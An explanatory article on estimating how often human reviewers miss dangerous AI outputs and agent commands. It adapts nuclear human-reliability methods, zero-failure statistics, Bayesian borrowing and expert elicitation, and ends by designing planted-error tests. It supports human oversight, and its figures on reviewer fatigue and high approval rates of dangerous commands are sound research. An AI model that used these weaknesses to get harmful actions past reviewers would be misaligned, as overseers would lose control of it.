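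One measured error rate can show that a method is wrong, but it isn't enough to correct the method for other conditions, because the bias may differ between them. For the tired developer, THERP predicted a miss rate of 0.42, while Anthropic's testers had one of 0.86. Multiplying the predicted odds of a miss by 8.8 would make the two agree. The same correction would raise THERP's prediction for a rested developer from 0.21 to 0.70. That assumes THERP is wrong by the same factor in both situations, but ASEP's bias was almost seven times as large in the top group as in the bottom one.

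In a trial within the exam study, two examiners independently applied ASEP to five tasks, and their HEPs differed by between 10% and a factor of four. A specialist in human reliability then adjusted both sets to reflect the same interpretation of the guidance, which reduced the differences to between 8% and 40%. This made the results more repeatable, but not necessarily more accurate, because any misreading by the specialist would affect both sets.

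Other tests of the methods have had more favorable results. In a 1997 study described in Bell and Holroyd's *Review of human reliability assessment methods* (2009), Barry Kirwan and colleagues tested THERP, HEART and JHEDI, a faster screening method. None of the three outperformed the others, and all reached a reasonable level of accuracy. Bell and Holroyd noted that the second generation of methods, which includes CREAM and ATHEANA, still lacked empirical validation at the time of their review.

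Between 2007 and 2011, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and other organisations ran two larger studies, one international and one in the United States. According to Chang and Franklin's *SACADA Data for HEP Estimates* (2018), several operating crews responded to a set of events in full-scale simulators, while separate teams of analysts used various methods to predict how the crews would perform. These tests work best for difficult tasks, because crews rarely fail easy ones. For example, if a task has a human error probability (HEP) of 0.01, there is an 89% chance that a dozen crews will all succeed, and that result would do little to distinguish it from a task with an HEP of 0.001.

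### What counts as one data point

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission first tried to collect human error data from real events. Its analysts wrote detailed accounts of what people did and why, about one event a month, and had finished around 20 when the project ended in 2011. Chang and Franklin explain that the accounts were useful for understanding behaviour but not for calculating human error probabilities (HEPs). The analysts had selected events with significant human performance problems, so nobody knew how often crews had handled the same situation well. Databases of AI incidents also record problems without showing how often people succeeded in similar situations.

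The Commission's next system, SACADA, collects data from the simulator training that operators have to do anyway. Each data point is one crew's attempt at one training objective, such as detecting the loss of emergency cooling water. Before the crews attempt the scenario, the instructors describe its conditions, including the workload, the time available and how clear the right decision is. Afterwards, each crew's performance gets one of four grades, from excellent to unsatisfactory.

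*Example Use of the SACADA Data to Inform HRA* (Chang, Franklin and Criscione, 2016) reports that the database held 7,042 usable data points by April 2015. Crews performed unsatisfactorily on 89 of them, or 1.3%. The share ranged from 0.7% for detecting and monitoring to 1.8% for carrying out actions.

Instructors can grade a crew unsatisfactory for performance that human reliability analysis would not count as a failure. One crew received this grade for taking too long to switch to the procedure for a poorly cooled reactor core, although the supervisor noticed and the delay did not affect control of the plant. Instructors grade against training standards, which are stricter than the analyst's usual test of whether the plant lost a function it needed. The equivalent in AI review would be to count an approval as a miss even if the reviewer cancelled it before the command ran.

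Seven thousand data points also leave very few once an analyst selects for particular conditions. Chang and colleagues selected decisions that crews made by following a procedure, with a clear choice, normal time and one crew member working without backup. None of the 201 was unsatisfactory. When crews had to rely on their own technical knowledge under otherwise identical conditions, one of 115 was unsatisfactory. Even if knowledge-based decisions were no riskier, a single failure would have a 36% chance of falling in that group. The 201 decisions also come from only 16 different tasks.

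SACADA's data on combined conditions are even harder to interpret. When crews had to understand a situation, they performed unsatisfactorily in 0.3% of cases with no adverse condition, 0.6% with one and 9.1% with two. With three or more, the rate fell to 1 in 130, or 0.8%. Neither adding nor multiplying the effects would predict this pattern. Chang and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including too little data and operators taking more care with difficult tasks. Since many crews go through the same scenario, one unusually hard exercise could also have produced most of the 12 failures with two adverse conditions.

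The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute's system, HuREX, divides the work much more finely. One opportunity for error is a single step, such as reading a pump's flow rate or closing a valve, and researchers identify the errors from recordings of training sessions and plant data. Park, Boring and Ulrich (2024), in *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability*, list 189 errors in 31,962 opportunities. Most of the data come from 165 training sessions in simulators of computerised control rooms between 2017 and 2019, with some from older analogue ones. The following are six of the 22 types of task:

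| Task | Errors ÷ opportunities | HEP |
|---|---|---|
| Checking whether an alarm has gone off | 1 ÷ 1,387 | 0.07% |
| Checking the state of an indicator | 19 ÷ 9,572 | 0.2% |
| Using a simple control, such as closing a valve | 37 ÷ 2,762 | 1.3% |
| Continuously controlling a changing process | 29 ÷ 556 | 5.2% |
| Identifying the plant's overall condition | 1 ÷ 197 | 0.5% |
| Diagnosing a fault | 0 ÷ 12 | No errors observed |

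HuREX's overall error rate of 0.6% can't be compared directly with SACADA's 1.3%, because completing one SACADA objective may take many HuREX steps. Only 213 of HuREX's opportunities for error, or 0.7%, involve interpreting a situation, which is most of what a reviewer of AI outputs does.

A third source, IDHEAS-DATA, compiles results that others have published. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, sorts findings from nuclear plants, other industries, laboratory experiments and expert judgement into 27 tables. Twenty cover individual conditions, including task complexity, interruptions, mental fatigue and time pressure. The rest cover topics such as combined conditions, the time people need, dependence between actions and recovery from errors.

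Most of these data went into IDHEAS-ECA, the method that predicted a miss rate of 0.25 for the tired developer. A laboratory experiment on sleepy people reading screens may resemble AI review more closely than anything recorded in a control room. But you can't tell from a weight in a manual whether it rests on many experiments or one expert's opinion, so anyone using it should trace it back to the original studies.

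### Computer screens and inexperienced operators

Even in the nuclear industry, the methods may not suit modern equipment. *The Assurance of Human Computer Interfaces and Interactions* (2020), a study for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, notes that safety claims about people using computers typically rely on methods that predate computer interfaces. Research for the regulator's predecessor a decade earlier had found that these methods can perform poorly on such interfaces. Newer approaches to errors of thinking were still incomplete. The study therefore gives more weight to evidence that designers looked for likely errors and reduced them than to a calculated human error probability (HEP).

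HuREX offers some evidence of what changes with the interface. Its researchers counted how often crews corrected an error during the exercise, either by themselves or after a colleague pointed it out. The table shows the errors they left uncorrected:

| Type of task | Analogue control rooms | Computerised control rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | 11 of 17 (65%) | 12 of 27 (44%) |
| Interpreting the situation | 6 of 8 (75%) | 1 of 1 |
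| Planning and giving instructions | 60 of 83 (72%) | 106 of 146 (73%) |
| Carrying out actions | 11 of 20 (55%) | 67 of 77 (87%) |
| All | 88 of 128 (69%) | 186 of 251 (74%) |

Crews in computerised control rooms corrected far fewer of their errors in carrying out actions than crews in analogue ones. Park and colleagues suggest that the extra work of finding the right screen may explain this. The two kinds of plant also differed in design, so the screens may not be the only cause.

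These figures come closer to a miss rate than any of the HEPs above, because their denominator is the number of errors already made. Trained professionals, working with colleagues in a purpose-built room, left about three-quarters of their own errors uncorrected. But they were also running a plant, whereas a reviewer's only task is to judge the output on the screen.

To collect data more cheaply, Idaho National Laboratory used two simplified simulators, each operated by one person. The participants were 36 licensed Korean operators and 36 nuclear engineering students. On the more complex simulator, students made errors on 0.95% of opportunities and operators on 0.30%. Across both simulators, students left 144 of their 150 errors uncorrected (96%), and operators left 64 of 79 (81%).

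Experience made a much bigger difference to judgement. When asked to identify the plant's overall condition, students made 9 errors in 30 attempts and operators made none in 30. With so few attempts, the students' true error rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%, but the difference between the two groups is unlikely to be due to chance.

The same experiments compared automatic and manual control while participants started up the reactor. Park and colleagues report that errors were 2.7 times as likely on tasks involving the automatic function. The estimate was 4.1 for students and 1.7 for licensed operators, and the operators' increase could be due to chance. Many students had stopped watching the core temperature while the automatic system raised the power. The result met only a lenient standard of statistical significance, but the situation resembles letting an AI agent work while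 doing something else.

### Do the numbers transfer to AI review?

Some of the differences between a control room and AI review can be checked against these data.

Results from the simplified simulators suggest that no fixed multiplier can adjust every nuclear human error probability for reviewers who lack operators' training. On the more complex simulator, students made about three times as many errors as operators overall, but when they had to identify the plant's condition, students made nine errors and operators made none. The students had taken courses in reactor theory and simulator operation, so the gap between operators and casual users is probably wider, especially for judgement.

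Another difference is that simulator instructors know the right answer because they chose the fault, whereas lawyers may disagree about whether an AI's summary of a contract is correct. If two specialists disagree about 5% of outputs, an HEP of 0.5% taken from control-room data is meaningless, because it is far smaller than the uncertainty about what counts as an error. The problem is smaller for commands that delete files, because somebody can test their effects.

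Crews in a simulator also expect trouble. The instructors introduce one malfunction after another, so an alarm usually signals a real problem. A developer may approve hundreds of harmless commands before seeing a dangerous one, and people become less willing to object when targets are rare. The HuREX error rate for checking alarms is 0.07%, while Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands. Rarity can't account for all of that difference, since alarms are designed to attract attention and a dangerous command looks like any other line of text. But an analyst who applied the alarm rate to permission prompts would underestimate the error rate by a factor of about 1,200.

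Finally, nuclear data have time to accumulate, while an AI model may be replaced within months. SACADA has been in use since 2012, and the HuREX training sessions in computerised control rooms span three years. Between analogue and computerised control rooms, crews corrected 45% of action errors in one and 13% in the other. A new model or a redesigned approval screen could change a reviewer's miss rate just as much.

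Nuclear analysts have a procedure for borrowing data from one task for another. In *Analyses Methods and Pilot Applications of SACADA Database*, Azarm, Kim and colleagues (2018) worked with 25,784 data points and described each task by 31 factors. To estimate the human error probability (HEP) for a new task, they look for recorded tasks that match it on the most important factors and as many others as possible. They combine close and less close matches only if a statistical test finds no conflict between their failure rates. For example, one failure in 103 attempts from tasks matching on 28 factors is compatible with none in 141 from tasks matching on 27, so they can combine them into one failure in 244 attempts.

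This procedure would be risky for AI review even if a task seemed to match. Chang and colleagues' factors for decisions include familiarity, uncertainty, workload and time, but not how rare a dangerous case is or whether a machine proposed the action. A prompt and a control-room decision could therefore match on all the listed factors and still have very different miss rates.

### Which entries to borrow

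The best candidates for transfer to AI review are the human error probabilities (HEPs) for simple steps that a reviewer and an operator perform in much the same way, but they should be given wide uncertainty. When Azarm and colleagues estimate the HEP for a combination of conditions and find that the data for the combination conflict with the data for each condition alone, they move their starting estimate up or down by a factor of ten and give it an error factor of 10. ASEP's predictions were also about eight times too high in the worst group. An error factor of 10 is therefore a reasonable minimum for AI review, though this is a judgement rather than a measured value.

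| HuREX entry | What it could stand for in AI review | Rate | Widened range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the state of an indicator | A trained reviewer with a checklist misreads a value on the screen | 0.2% | 0.02% to 2% |
| Using a simple control | A reviewer decides to reject an output but forgets to, or presses the wrong button | 1.3% | 0.13% to 13% |
| Crew leaves its own error uncorrected | A team fails to notice later that it approved a wrong output | 74% | 22% to 97% |

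In the last row, the factor of ten applies to the odds, because ten times 74% would exceed 100%. This entry needs more caution than the other two, since checking one's own work afterwards is only loosely similar to reviewing an AI's. It is useful mainly as a warning against assuming that somebody will notice a bad approval later.

The first two entries have little effect on the THERP prediction for the tired developer. When they replace the handbook's values for reading the prompt and pressing the right key, the predicted miss rate stays at 0.42. Even with both at the top of their ranges, it rises only to 0.57.

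Error rates for judgement tasks can't safely be applied to AI supervision, however much their uncertainty ranges are widened. HuREX records one error in 197 attempts at identifying a plant's condition, or 0.51%. Multiplying that rate by 100 gives 51%, far below the 86% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers approved.

The measured effects of working conditions can at least suggest what to test first. The simulator result on automation is a good reason to compare reviewers who watch an agent as it works against reviewers who do something else during that time. Until someone runs that comparison, a planner could reasonably allow for anything from no effect to a fourfold increase in errors. If the miss rate is already high, the planner should apply the increase to the odds of a miss, not to the rate itself.

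## Estimating a rate when no failures have been recorded

An organisation that has recorded no misses cannot conclude from this alone that its review works. Its reviewers may have caught every wrong output, but they may also have approved some without anyone noticing. Or perhaps nobody kept records, in which case "no failures" means only that nobody remembers one.

If reviewers caught every error in a test with planted errors, the number of planted errors they faced sets an upper limit on their miss rate. If the only evidence is that no harm has come to light, the limit is much weaker and may not exist. Without records there is no denominator, so an analyst has to rely on other people's data or on expert judgement. The survey by Wu and colleagues suggests that this is common.

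### What a run of catches can prove

Suppose a company plants *n* errors and its reviewers catch them all. If the verdicts are independent, the chance of that happening is:

**chance of *n* catches in a row = (1 − miss rate)ⁿ**

The 95% upper limit is the miss rate at which the chance of an unbroken run of *n* catches falls to 5%. At higher miss rates, the chance is even lower. For large *n*, the limit is close to 3 ÷ *n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

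| Miss rate to rule out | Errors that reviewers must catch in a row |
|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 |
| 1% or more | 299 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 |

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom claimed that their patients had no deaths or complications. The paper advises using the rule only when *n* is above 30. For 20 catches, it gives 15%, and the exact limit is 13.9%.

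The planted errors also have to differ from one another. If a reviewer catches the same deletion command 29 times, the result is closer to one observation than to 29, because it shows that they recognise that one command.

An upper limit is a poor best guess, because the true rate is probably well below it. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, suggest 2 ÷ (5*n*) instead, which is 2% after 20 catches. In one of their examples, a hospital had two complications in 500 insertions of feeding tubes, or 0.4%. It then had a radiologist check each tube, and the next 125 insertions had no complications. The formula gives 0.32% for the new procedure, which they take as a sign that the risk has fallen. But if the risk had stayed at 0.4%, there would have been a 61% chance of 125 insertions without a complication. The formula can give an estimate when a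 decision can't wait, but a lower estimate doesn't by itself establish that a new way of reviewing is safer than the old one.

### Ten thousand outputs without known harm

A company that has never planted errors may point to its history instead: people have reviewed 10,000 outputs, and no harm has come to light. The rule of three gives a limit of 3 in 10,000, or 0.0003, and it is tempting to call this the miss rate. However, harm comes to light only if an output is dangerous, the reviewer misses it and somebody later discovers the damage. The limit therefore applies to the product of all three:

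**prevalence × miss rate × chance of discovery ≤ 0.0003**

Dividing 0.0003 by the prevalence and the chance of discovery gives the limit on the miss rate itself.

| Dangerous outputs | Chance that a miss comes to light | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100% | 3% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 30% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 30% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | None |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | None |

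If one output in 10,000 is dangerous, the reviewers have probably seen about one. Even if they approved every dangerous output and every miss was discovered, the chance of a clean record would be 37%. If each miss had only a 10% chance of being discovered, the chance of a clean record would be 90%, and the company would need a clean record over a million outputs to show that the reviewers miss less than 30% of dangerous outputs.

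An audit of approved outputs can help estimate the chance that a miss is reported. If the auditor finds ten misses and none had been reported, that chance is at most about 26%, with 95% confidence.

The clean record does put an upper limit on the rate of known harm, which may be what a customer or insurer wants to know. But a limit of 0.0003 still allows up to 300 known harms in a million outputs, and it holds only while the prevalence of dangerous commands stays the same. If the company switches to an agent that proposes them ten times as often, its reviewers will have to catch dangerous commands, which they may never have had to do before.

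### Starting from a prior

Bayesian estimation combines test results with a prior, a description of which miss rates seemed plausible before the test. The usual choice is a Beta distribution. Its two parameters, *a* and *b*, act like *a* imaginary misses and *b* imaginary catches, and the analyst adds the real ones to them:

**Beta(*a*, *b*) becomes Beta(*a* + misses, *b* + catches)**

**estimated miss rate = (*a* + misses) ÷ (*a* + *b* + misses + catches)**

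An analyst who wants the prior to have little influence can choose the Jeffreys prior, which adds half a miss and half a catch to the observed counts. If reviewers then catch all 20 planted errors, the posterior distribution is Beta(0.5, 20.5), and the estimated miss rate is 0.5 ÷ 21, or 2.4%. A uniform prior, which treats every miss rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible, adds one miss and one catch.

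| Starting point | Estimated miss rate after 20 catches | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| No prior | 0% | 13.9% |
| Uniform prior, Beta(1, 1) | 4.5% | 13.3% |
| Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 2.4% | 9.0% |

Both priors are supposed to be neutral, yet one estimate is almost twice the other. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) argues that no prior is neutral when there are no failures to outweigh it. It also objects that these priors put half of their probability on rates above 50%, which is absurd for an event such as a serious drug reaction. That objection is weaker for AI review, where Anthropic's testers missed 86% of dangerous commands.

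Winkler and colleagues prefer a prior that includes existing knowledge. In their example, 167 patients receive a new X-ray contrast agent and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the risk. The old agent's risk was 0.15%, so they choose a prior with that average and give it the weight of only 28 patients. With this prior, the estimated risk is 0.022% and the upper limit is 0.11%.

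The example also shows that an informative prior can strongly affect an estimate without anyone noticing. If the new agent had the same risk as the old one, there would be a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients, so the data are only weak evidence that the new agent is safer. The estimated risk still falls to a seventh of the old agent's, because under the prior a risk very close to zero is by far the most likely. Anyone who uses such a prior should report the estimate both before and after including the data, and try a few other priors with the same average.

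### Borrowing from a similar study at a discount

Reliability engineers face the same problem with equipment that has never failed. *Zero failure data* (Atwood and Vaurio, 2014) describes using data from similar equipment, which often gives more accurate results than a supposedly neutral prior. An organisation can likewise use results from a study of other reviewers, but should give each one less weight than a result from its own reviewers.

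Suppose a company's developers catch all 20 dangerous commands that it plants, and the company wants to borrow from Anthropic's experiment, in which testers approved 910 dangerous commands and blocked 143. If it gives each borrowed result a weight of 1%, the 1,053 testers count as about ten and a half. The calculation then has three steps:

1. Begin with the Jeffreys prior, which is 0.5 misses and 0.5 catches.
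2. Add 1% of the borrowed results, which is 9.10 misses and 1.43 catches. The prior is now Beta(9.60, 1.93), with an average miss rate of 83%.
3. Add the company's own results, which are no misses and 20 catches. The final distribution is Beta(9.60, 21.93).

**estimated miss rate = 9.60 ÷ (9.60 + 21.93) = 30%**

The weight almost entirely determines the answer:

| Weight of each borrowed result | Estimated miss rate | 95% interval |
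|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 0% to 12% |
| 1% | 30% | 16% to 47% |
| 10% | 72% | 64% to 80% |
| 100% | 85% | 83% to 87% |

The intervals in the lower rows are narrow because the borrowed study is large, even though its participants may differ from the supervisors being assessed. None of the intervals reflects uncertainty about the weight.

Drug companies are also tempted to choose a convenient weight. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addressed this in its January 2026 draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics*, by recommending that companies specify and justify the prior in the trial's protocol. Before borrowing outside data, companies should consider the data's quality and relevance, the design of the studies that produced them and whether data on individual patients are available. By these standards Anthropic's study deserves a low weight,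 because its testers had no code of their own at stake and Anthropic published no individual results.

Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, adds that companies should work out how a design will perform before using it. In the developers' test, with a 1% weight and 20 planted commands, the best possible result gives an estimate of 30%. If the company will rely on its developers only when the estimate is below 20%, the test can't succeed, so the company should plant more commands or borrow less.

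The two sets of results in the example also conflict. People who miss 86% of dangerous commands would have less than one chance in a trillion of catching 20 in a row. Either these developers are much better than the testers or the company's planted commands were much easier to spot, so an estimate of 72% describes neither group. Azarm and colleagues' rule for nuclear data is to combine results only when their failure rates are compatible, which would rule out borrowing here.

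A mixture prior makes this check part of the calculation. Before the test, the company might give a 50% probability to its developers resembling the testers, represented by the borrowed results at a weight of 10%, and 50% to the Jeffreys prior. The probability that the developers resemble the testers drops to about 5% after two catches in a row and is negligible after 20. The calculation can't show whether the planted commands were too easy, so somebody still has to compare them with real ones.

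### Asking experts for the number

When there are no suitable data to borrow, analysts ask people who know the work, which is ordinary practice in nuclear safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Employment of Empirical Data and Bayesian Methods in Human Reliability Analysis* (2007) explains that analysts use considerable judgement because the events of interest are rare and databases contain only a few of them. Some methods also have expert estimates built in. For example, Xing, Parry and colleagues (2017), in *An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS)*, took their human error probabilities from a structured panel of experts.

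The simplest technique is direct estimation, in which each expert reads a detailed description of the task and states the probability of an error. The experts can work alone, revise their estimates after seeing everyone else's, or discuss the task until they agree, though they may not reach agreement. When Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, asked pilots, controllers and ground staff about errors with a new landing system, their estimates for one error ranged from 0.00002 to 0.0011, a factor of 55. The organisers used the geometric mean instead, which multiplies *k* estimates together and takes the *k*th root.

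The geometric mean works well for small probabilities but can mislead when reviewers miss a large share of errors. If five experts estimate a miss rate at 5%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 90%, the geometric mean is 29%. The same estimates stated as catch rates (95%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 10%) have a geometric mean of 45%, which implies a miss rate of 55%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds avoids this contradiction, because it gives a miss rate of 39% whichever way the experts state their estimates.

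In paired comparison, experts see two tasks at a time and say which is more prone to error, so they don't have to estimate probabilities. The analyst uses the bell curve to turn the proportion of experts choosing each task into positions on a scale. Two tasks are further apart if eight experts in ten choose the same one than if six in ten do. The analyst can convert these positions into error rates only by including some tasks whose rates are known. Each expert also has to make many comparisons, 45 for ten tasks and 595 for 35.

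### A worked case of SLIM

In the Success Likelihood Index Method (SLIM), which Embrey and colleagues developed for the US nuclear industry, experts judge working conditions instead. They choose the conditions that matter most, give them weights that add up to 1, and rate the task on each from 1 (worst) to 9 (best). The index is the sum of the weighted ratings. SLIM assumes that the logarithm of the human error probability (HEP) falls in a straight line as the index rises. Two tasks with known error rates, called anchors, determine the line.

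The table applies SLIM to the tired developer who approves an agent's commands late in the day. The weights and ratings are invented.

| Condition | Weight | Rating | Weight × rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| How clearly the danger stands out | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| How manageable the number of prompts is | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| How rested the developer is | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 |
| How well the developer knows the commands | 0.2 | 6 | 1.2 |
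| Index | | | 3.0 |

Suppose the experts give the first anchor, the task of Anthropic's testers, an index of 2. The testers missed 86.4% of dangerous commands. The second anchor, a nuclear crew's task of checking an indicator, gets an index of 8, and crews made errors on it 0.2% of the time in the Korean simulator data.

**slope = (log 0.002 − log 0.864) ÷ (8 − 2) = (−2.699 + 0.063) ÷ 6 = −0.439**

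**log HEP = −0.063 − 0.439 × (3 − 2) = −0.502, so HEP = 0.31**

The predicted miss rate is 31%. Other anchors, or a different rating of the same anchor, would change it considerably:

| Anchors | Predicted miss rate |
|---|---|
| Testers at 2, indicator check at 8 | 31% |
| Testers at 1, indicator check at 8 | 15% |
| Testers at 2, airport screeners at 7 | 65% |
| Airport screeners at 7, indicator check at 8 | Impossible (far above 100%) |

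The screeners are those who missed 21% of the real items in covert tests. In the last row, both anchors are tasks done under good conditions, and the line has to be extrapolated far beyond them to reach the developer. Anchors should therefore lie on either side of the task and preferably come from similar work.

A third task with a known rate can show that a line is wrong. The line through the testers and the indicator check predicts that the screeners, at an index of 7, would miss about 0.5% of prohibited items, but they missed 21%. With these ratings, no single straight line fits all three tasks, so the 31% estimate is not very reliable.

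### How accurate the experts are

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission paid for a test of direct estimation and paired comparison in the 1980s. Comer, Seaver and colleagues (1984), in *Generating Human Reliability Estimates Using Expert Judgment*, report that the experts' judgements were consistent and that estimates from different techniques and sources agreed fairly well. The researchers preferred direct estimation because it was easier to use and seemed to give better results. The project produced human error probabilities (HEPs) for 35 tasks at one type of nuclear reactor.

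Estimates can agree with each other and still be wrong. Comer and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't check the estimates against actual error rates, because nobody had those figures. They still recommended the approach as a feasible way to get numbers that analysts needed. Reviewing AI outputs is a new subject even for experts, so there is less reason to expect their estimates to be accurate than for tasks that operators have performed for decades.

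An organisation can at least test whether its experts know how uncertain they are. It asks them questions that it knows the answers to and they don't, and they answer each with a range they are 90% sure contains the true value. For a well-calibrated expert, about nine ranges in ten should contain it. If only four do on a test of ten questions, the expert is almost certainly overconfident, since someone with accurate 90% ranges would do that badly about once in 7,000 tests. The best-known version, Roger Cooke's classical model, gives more weight to experts whose ranges are both well calibrated and narrow. If narrowness didn't count, an expert could score well by answering "between 0% and 100%" nearly every time.

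Published experiments can supply the questions. The organisation might ask what share of deliberately altered AI scores teachers caught in a study of teaching videos (44%), or what share of dangerous material airport screeners found in covert tests (79%). Experts who already know the results have to skip those questions. Ten questions aren't enough to separate good experts from mediocre ones, because someone whose 90% ranges contain the answer only 70% of the time has a 38% chance of giving at least eight ranges that contain it. An expert who is well calibrated about airport screening may not be well calibrated about code, so most of the questions should concern the task being assessed.

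### Reporting the range and the decision

The company with 20 catches could honestly report a miss rate of 2%, 14% or 30%, depending on the method. A reader needs to know the range, the evidence for each end of it and the decision the estimate is meant to inform.

Suppose the company expects 100 dangerous commands a year, each of which would do $10,000 of damage if it ran. A backup system that prevents all of this damage costs $200,000 a year.

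**break-even miss rate = cost of the backups ÷ (dangerous commands × damage from each) = 200,000 ÷ (100 × 10,000) = 20%**

The backups are worth buying if developers miss more than 20% of dangerous commands. The company's own test gives a range of 0% to 12%, so on that evidence it should not buy them. Including the borrowed results at a weight of 1% changes the range to 16% to 47%, which contains the 20% break-even point. A useful report would therefore state that the decision depends on whether Anthropic's testers resemble the company's developers. It should also give a range for the number of dangerous commands, because the break-even point rises to 40% if there are only 50 a year.

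A report that gives only a cautious upper limit can mislead. Quigley and colleagues note that the pessimism compounds when several such limits are multiplied together. Winkler and colleagues describe a case in which a cautious limit on a test's false-positive rate made a disorder seem less likely. The newborn daughter of one of them was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her estimated chance of having the disorder was about 2% when the false-positive rate came from the rule of three, and about 5% when it came from an estimate that took account of what experts knew about the test.

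The choice of estimate can also affect how reliable a reviewer's objections appear. Suppose a reviewer raises no false alarms on 300 outputs known to be sound, catches 70% of errors, and works where one output in 1,000 is wrong. About 7% of the reviewer's objections would be correct if the false-alarm rate were at its upper limit of 1%, and about 30% if it were at the Jeffreys estimate of 0.17%. A manager who saw only the 7% figure would have more reason to ignore the objections.

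Very low estimates need caution because rare causes left out of the calculation may matter more than those included. *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA* (Presley, Parry and colleagues, 2016) discusses nuclear guidance which suggests that the probability of several people's errors occurring together should not go below about 0.00001. Below that level, a random event such as a heart attack could be the likelier cause of failure. Three reviewers who each miss 1% of errors would have a joint miss rate of 0.000001 if they were independent, which is below this minimum. Presley and colleagues don't want analysts to apply a minimum everywhere, since it can distort the ranking of risks and doesn't show what to improve. They argue that if the minimum is close to the threshold for a decision, an arbitrary limit shouldn't determine the decision alone.

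### Whether to state a number at all

Some people would rather give no number than a weak one. If someone copies a figure of 31% from a SLIM calculation into a safety plan without the anchors and ratings behind it, it looks like a measurement. The next reader may multiply it by other figures, compare the result with a legal limit and treat the question as settled. Someone who wants a particular answer can also get it by choosing the right prior, weight or anchor. Saying that the rate is unknown might instead persuade the organisation to run a test or add a safeguard that doesn't depend on reviewers.

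However, the organisation still has to decide whether to rely on review. If the company in the example doesn't buy the backups, it is acting as if its developers miss less than 20% of dangerous commands. That assumption is harder to challenge if the plan leaves out the number, because it is difficult to know what evidence would count against "a qualified person reviews every command".

This reply justifies stating something less precise than a single figure. To decide about backups, the company only needs to judge whether the miss rate is above or below 20%, and how bad it would be to get that wrong. If the evidence can't support even that, the company should plan as if its developers caught nothing.

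## Designing a data collection that would settle the rate

The company deciding whether to buy backups needs to know whether its developers miss more than 20% of dangerous commands. It can find out with planted errors and audits, provided it records enough about each review to tell which people, conditions and AI system the result applies to.

### What to record about each review

Software can log most of the fields below without extra work for reviewers, but a specialist has to supply the ground truth, the severity and the reason for a miss.

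| Field | What to record | What it makes possible to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Exactly what was on the screen, marked as planted or real | Separate miss rates for planted and real errors |
| Ground truth | The correct verdict, who set it and how | Miss rate, false-alarm rate and prevalence |
| Verdict | Approved, rejected, edited, passed on or never reviewed | Share of wrong outputs that skip review |
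| Time spent | Seconds from display to verdict | Share of approvals too fast for reading; hours per error caught |
| Time on shift | Minutes since the start and since the last break | Effect of fatigue |
| Queue length | Outputs waiting, and outputs already reviewed that day | Effect of workload |
| Interface version | Version of the review screen | Effect of a redesign |
| AI version | Model and settings | Whether the rate survives a new model |
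| Reviewer code | A random code instead of a name | How much reviewers differ |
| Severity | A score for the harm the output could do | Miss rate for serious errors alone |
| Error type, if missed | A code such as "did not look" | Which remedy would prevent most misses |

For each audited output, the record also needs to include its probability of being sampled, so that the analyst can scale up the results.

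Shi and colleagues also asked their raters to rate their confidence in each answer on a five-point scale. The same question would be easy to add to this data collection. If reviewers are fully confident when they approve dangerous commands, asking them to look again at cases they're unsure about won't help.

The ground truth has to be very accurate. Shi and colleagues required reference answers to be at least 90% accurate, which is too loose for measuring a miss rate to within a few percentage points. Suppose reviewers miss 15% of dangerous commands, but 10% of the commands planted as dangerous are actually harmless, and reviewers correctly approve 98% of those. Those correct approvals would be counted as misses, so the measured miss rate would be about 23% instead of 15%.

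**measured miss rate = 0.9 × 15% + 0.1 × 98% = 23%**

To keep this bias below one percentage point, no more than about 1.2% of the planted errors can be harmless.

Queue length is easy to overlook when deciding what to log, and it is difficult to reconstruct later. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulates a reviewer who is reliable up to a set number of reviews and then gets worse. An automated filter that sends this reviewer more of the doubtful actions could increase the number of dangerous actions that get through. The simulation assumes the decline, so it isn't evidence that real reviewers get worse, but a company that logs queue length can check whether its own reviewers do.

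### How many planted errors it takes

The number of errors depends on the likely miss rate and on the margin of error the company will accept, here with 95% confidence:

**errors needed = 1.96² × miss rate × (1 − miss rate) ÷ margin²**

Estimating a miss rate near 15% to within 3 percentage points at 95% confidence requires a sample of 545 errors (1.96² × 0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 0.03²).

| Margin | Errors needed if the miss rate is near 15% | Errors needed if it is near 50% |
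|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 49 | 97 |
| 5 points | 196 | 385 |
| 3 points | 545 | 1,068 |
| 1 point | 4,899 | 9,604 |

These numbers are for one set of conditions. A company that wants a separate rate for each of the six combinations of three fatigue levels and two interfaces needs to plant about 3,270 errors. If it plants them in 1% of outputs, reviewers have to check about 327,000 outputs. Thirty people who each review 100 a day would take 109 working days.

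The formula also assumes that every verdict is independent, but verdicts by the same person tend to be alike. If a careless reviewer judges 20 of the planted errors, those 20 verdicts reveal less about reviewers in general than 20 verdicts by different people. The usual correction is:

**multiplier = 1 + (errors per reviewer − 1) × correlation**

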